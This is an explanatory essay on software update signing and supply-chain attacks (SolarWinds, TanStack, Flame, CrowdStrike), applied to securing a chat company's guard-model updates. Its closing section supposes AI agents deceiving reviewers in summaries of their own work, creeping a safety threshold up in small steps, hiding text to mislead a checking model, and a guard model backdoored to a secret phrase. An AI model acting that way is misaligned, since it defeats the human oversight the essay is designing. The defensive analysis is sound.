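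The hijacking of Notepad++, a text editor, looked similar, but the attackers apparently needed no key, and a strict signature check would have stopped them. It began in June 2025, according to the developer's statement, reproduced by Aix-Marseille Université CERT. Tom's Hardware's *Notepad++ update server hijacked in targeted attacks* explains that the attackers redirected selected users to a false manifest, which pointed to a malicious installer. TechRadar's *Notepad++ hit by suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers* reports that they exploited weak checks in the updater and kept some access until 2 December.

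### Software changed before signing

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. In early 2020, attackers planted malware on its build server, the machine that turns source code into the finished program. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Whenever the server built Orion, the malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then put the original back, so developers who read the source code saw nothing wrong.

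SolarWinds signed the program with the backdoor in it and distributed it from March. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The attackers used the backdoor against far fewer, including nine US federal agencies, and nobody noticed until December. The signature covered the whole program as it left the build server, including the backdoor. Requiring signatures from three of five people would not have helped if all the signers had approved the hash of that file.

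A more recent attack exploited an automated release process. TanStack publishes free code libraries for web developers through npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build security, describes what happened on 11 May 2026:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions before anyone had accepted it.
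2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, the planted files read a login token from the machine's memory and used it to publish malicious packages.

An attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, according to Rapid7. Each version came with a valid signed record that correctly named the project's repository and release workflow. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

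### OpenAI replaces its certificates twice

Malicious packages can also reach the signing key. On 31 March 2026, an automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a code library. The workflow had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT and three other programs. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that the malware probably did not steal the certificate, because of when each part of the workflow ran, but OpenAI still replaced it.

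The cause was a configuration error. The workflow referred to one of its components by a label that could later point to different code, instead of by a fixed hash. It also had no minimum waiting period before using newly published packages.

OpenAI had to replace certificates again in May, after the TanStack malware infected two employees' computers and stole some credentials from the company's source code repositories. Those repositories contained signing certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows, and OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) also mentions Android keys. The company had begun introducing waiting periods after the first incident, but the two computers did not have them yet. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with its certificates in either case.

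Mac users had some protection even if a thief had the certificate, because by default macOS also requires Apple to approve an app, a step called notarisation. OpenAI arranged to block new approvals under the old certificates. Notarisation works like a second required signature, but in the March incident the same workflow had access to both the certificate and the credentials for requesting Apple's approval. The chat company should not let one machine obtain both approvals an update needs.

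### A certificate forged through a weak hash

Flame, a spying program discovered in the Middle East in May 2012, exploited a mathematical weakness. It infected perhaps a thousand computers, partly by posing as Windows Update to other machines on the same network. Windows traced the signature on its file back to Microsoft, although Microsoft had never signed the file.

Microsoft ran a service that automatically issued licensing certificates to business customers and signed them using MD5, an old hash function. In 2004, researchers had found two inputs with the same MD5 hash, and in 2008 another team used this weakness to forge the certificate of a certification authority. Flame's makers used a similar method:

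1. Prepare two certificates, A for ordinary licensing and B for signing Windows software.
2. Add calculated filler to both until MD5(A) = MD5(B).
3. Get Microsoft's service to issue and sign A.
4. Copy the signature to B. It is valid there too, because it covers only the hash.

In step 2 the attackers had to predict the serial number and time that the service would put into A. Unpredictable serial numbers would have made this impractical, and SHA-256 would have prevented the collision. The attackers did not need the collision for older versions of Windows, because those versions accepted ordinary licensing certificates for signing software. In June 2012 Microsoft revoked the certificates involved.

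### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs in the core of Windows and looks for signs of attack. The company regularly sends it channel files, which contain patterns of suspicious behaviour, much as the chat company sends rule files to its guard. On 19 July 2024, a faulty channel file crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that provide essential services.

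CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of pattern had 21 fields, while Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for months because every earlier pattern had a wildcard in the last field, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. The new file required a specific value in that field, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

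CrowdStrike had tested this type of pattern with 12 automated test cases, all with a wildcard in field 21. A separate program checked the new file before release, but it also assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again when they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of them were back online.

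Falcon checked that the file was authentic. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) describes an encrypted connection to a server whose certificate Falcon recognises, followed by a comparison of SHA-256 hashes. It lists no separate signature on the channel file, but a signature would not have blocked the file, because CrowdStrike itself had released it. Microsoft's certification tests covered Falcon only with the channel files that existed when the tests were run.

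The chat company could make the same mistake. Suppose its enforcement code expects three fields in each rule, and the safety team signs a file whose rules have four. All 1,000 servers might crash at once. If the code instead treats a crash as a score of 0, the servers would keep answering with no guard, which is worse because the failure might go unnoticed.

### Which measures would have worked

The table shows what four measures could have done if everyone who received the software had insisted on them:

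| Failure | Independent rebuild | Public log of signatures | Staged rollout | Tests by the software's maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Stopped it | Exposed it | No help | No help |
| ASUS | Stopped it | Exposed it | Unlikely to help | No help |
| SolarWinds | Stopped it | No help | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help |
| Flame | Stopped it | Exposed it | No help | No help |
| TanStack | Stopped it | Helped only if users waited | Helped if users waited | No help |
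| CrowdStrike | No help | No help | Limited the damage | Stopped it |

Testing by the maker could not have stopped Stuxnet, Flame or the ASUS attack because the attackers never submitted their files for testing. Independent rebuilding looks like the best defense against attackers, but it is the hardest to put into practice.

### Rebuilding the software independently

A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces the same file, byte for byte. A second builder with separate machines can then repeat the build and compare hashes. The SolarWinds malware was on the company's own build server, so a clean server would have produced a different file.

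Many builds differ for harmless reasons, such as the time of the build or the order of the files. In *No Snake Oil* (2026), Dietrich, White and their colleagues tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular Python packages with two automated tools. One tool produced a package for 68.0% of the releases, but only 15.4% of those packages were identical to the published ones. For the other tool, the figures were 56.5% and 19.1%.

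The researchers then wrote a program that removes known harmless differences before comparing packages. It matched 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that used the same source code as the original. In 1,400 of the first tool's 3,343 failures, the tool could not locate the source code.

A project that controls its own builds can reproduce a much larger share of them. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that over 98% of Debian's builds could be reproduced using files that record how each original build was made. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages must be reproducible to enter the collection that becomes its next release.

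Reproducible builds protect users only if somebody repeats them and devices act on the result. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few independent verifiers exist. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes one, and reports that the software running such verifiers is not yet fully reproducible. Repeating a build also won't reveal a backdoor in the source code or a tampered compiler that every builder uses, because the resulting files will still match.

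The chat company could build its enforcement code on two of its own machines and have the outside evaluator build it on a third. The servers would install the code only if at least two of the three machines, including the evaluator's, had signed the same hash. The company has to rely on records and tests for the guard model's weights, because rebuilding them means repeating the training, which is expensive and rarely gives exactly the same numbers.

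### Signed build records

in-toto is a framework for recording how people and machines produced a piece of software. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files pass between them. Whoever carries out a step signs a record with the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A verifier then checks that the output of each step matches the input of the next.

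Suppose the chat company's plan has three steps: build, test and package. If someone replaces the guard's enforcement code after the tests, the hash recorded by the packaging step won't match the one from the test step, and the servers reject the update. But the SolarWinds malware changed the source code during the build step, so the record would have contained the correct hash of a program with a backdoor, and in-toto would not necessarily have caught it.

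SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well the build system protects its records. At Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the software and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from affecting one another and keep its signing secrets away from the code it is building.

Some reports described the malicious TanStack packages as having Level 3 records. The SLSA project replies that npm's records reach only Level 2, and that a true Level 3 system would have blocked the poisoned cache. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but its rules explicitly prohibit one build from planting files in another's cache.

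SLSA also admits that the usual checks would have missed the attack. A user who accepted packages only from TanStack's repository and release workflow would still have accepted the malicious ones, because the records accurately showed that they came from there. But both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by a failed run could have detected the attack within minutes.

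A newer part of the standard covers source code. It adds a record of who made each change and whether the project's review rules were followed. The company's servers could use this record to reject enforcement code that nobody had reviewed, but it can't show how carefully a reviewer read the code.

### Public logs of signatures

An HSM's log doesn't record signatures that a thief makes elsewhere with a copied key. A transparency log can reveal them. It is a public list of signatures, and nobody can secretly delete an entry. If the servers install only updates that appear in the log, a thief who signs an update with a stolen key has to publish evidence of the theft before the servers will install that update.

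The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, like the one LMS uses for its one-time keys, and the log's operator signs the top hash. In a log with a million entries, 20 neighbouring hashes (640 bytes) are enough to prove that the log contains an update. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

A dishonest operator could still show one tree to the servers and another to the company. To prevent this, several independent organisations can check each new tree against the previous one and sign its top hash. The servers then require those signatures as well.

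Someone also has to check the log. Sigstore, a signing service whose log covers many open-source projects, recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its release, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025). No person could check that many by hand, but a simple program can search the log for one company's keys and compare the entries with the company's list of planned releases.

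The comparison has to happen before the servers install the update. In the TanStack attack, all the malicious packages were published within six minutes. The chat company could make its servers wait an hour after an update enters the log before installing it, and require an extra signature for urgent repairs that skip the wait.

### Staged rollout with an automatic halt

After the crash, CrowdStrike began releasing channel files in stages. Each file goes to a small group of machines first and moves to a larger group only if no problems appear. Customers can also now choose when and where to install these files. If the faulty file had gone first to 1% of the machines that crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

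The chat company could install an update on 10 servers, then on 100, then on all 1,000. A monitoring program would pause the rollout if, for example, any server crashed or the share of blocked requests changed by more than a fifth. The program should only be able to pause a rollout, not install anything. But an attacker who controlled it could still delay a security fix, so every pause should alert the staff.

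The company can use signatures to enforce the stages. The key holders first sign a manifest that lists only the ten servers, then sign a second manifest for the rest after seeing the results. An attacker who takes over the release system then can't skip the first stage. For an urgent repair, the stages could last ten and twenty minutes, so every server has the new version within an hour.

A crash shows up quickly, but an increase in missed attacks may not. Suppose the company receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The old guard misses 5% of the dangerous ones and the new guard misses 15%. The first ten servers receive about ten dangerous requests a day, so they would miss one or two with the new guard instead of one or none with the old, a difference too small to detect from one day's results.

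It would be better to run both guards on every server for a day, with the old one still making the decisions. The new guard would miss about 150 dangerous requests and the old one about 50. The old guard would therefore block at least 100 dangerous requests that the new one would have let through, and people could review a sample of these disagreements. Running two guards takes about twice as much computing power.

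Waiting to install an update does little against an attacker whose malware can stay inactive. The ASUS malware stayed inactive on machines that were not on its target list, and the SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks. A guard model with a hidden backdoor might behave normally until a request contained a secret phrase.

### Tests before approval

CrowdStrike's tests failed partly because they used different data from the file it eventually released. It now tests every new set of patterns, and tests each field with something other than a wildcard. The chat company should likewise load the exact files it plans to release into the same enforcement code that its servers run. The tests should include:

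- dangerous requests that the old guard blocked, including every attack that led to an earlier repair
- harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones
- empty, very long and badly formed requests
- rule files that use every field, and files with a field too many or too few
- a deliberate crash of the guard model, to confirm that the server stops answering

If the guard blocks all 3,000 dangerous requests in a random test sample, the company can be about 95% confident that the guard misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of that kind. The result does not apply to new kinds of attack. A supplier who knows the test requests could train a guard to block those particular requests, so the outside evaluator should keep some of its tests secret.

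The test machine should sign a report that includes the hash of the manifest. The signing machine can then reject any update without a matching report, including one whose files were changed after the tests.

### How organisations sign in practice

Many organisations sign their software but rarely check signatures. For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations. All 18 said their teams signed final products. Only two, both from the same organisation, said they checked the signature from the build stage before release, and three said they checked signatures on software from outside suppliers.

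Fourteen of the 18 people worked in teams that asked their own developers to sign code changes, though some treated this as optional. One said, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen." Four described signing mainly as a way to satisfy a rule. Another asked whether people who sign a package know that all its parts are correct.

The sample was small, and the researchers recruited many of the participants through professional contacts and a conference committee. Most had years of experience in software security, so ordinary companies probably check even less. Public software collections had little signing before it became easier. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites earlier surveys that found signatures for about 4% of Python projects in 2016. A 2023 study it also cites, which used a different measure, found them for 0.5%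 or fewer of Python and npm packages.

### When AI agents write most of the code

Approval can easily become a formality if AI agents produce code faster than people can read it. Suppose agents write 6,000 lines of new safety code a week for the chat company, and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. Each reviewer needs 20 hours a week to read it all, so a rule requiring three signatures takes 60 hours of staff time a week. Under that pressure, people will probably start to skim.

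How much a signer can check depends on the file. Anyone can read a three-character threshold or the changed lines of a rule file. A person can review the enforcement code if the company keeps it short and rarely changes it. A guard model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it is safe, so the signer has to rely on the supplier's signature, the training records and the test results.

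The company can therefore strictly limit changes to the code that decides whether to block a reply, while letting agents write any number of tests and reporting tools. It could cap each update to that code at 200 lines. An agent that needed more would have to divide the work into parts that people had time to read.

Signers should not rely on an agent's summary of its own work, because the agent might leave something out by mistake or try to deceive them. A simple program that no agent can edit should show the exact differences between the old and new files. It should also compare the new files with the last version that went through a full evaluation. Otherwise an agent could raise the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 in five steps of 0.02, each of which looked harmless.

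A second AI model, preferably from a different developer, can check the first model's code for faults. It may still miss the same faults as the first model, and text hidden in the code could mislead it. Its report is useful evidence for the signers, but it should not count as one of the required signatures.

An agent can safely build an update, run the tests, prepare the manifest and ask people to review it. It could also sign with a test key that only isolated test servers accept. But neither an agent nor an automated workflow should be able to trigger a signature that production servers accept. The TanStack attacker did not need anyone to approve the malicious packages.

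The strongest argument for an exception is speed, because an agent might detect a new attack while the key holders are asleep. But the agent does not need a signing key to respond, because every server already stores the stricter settings that the safety team signed for use when updates stop arriving. The company could let the agent switch those settings on but require a person to switch them off. If the agent made a mistake or an attacker controlled it, the servers would block too many harmless requests and disable some features until a person restored the normal settings.
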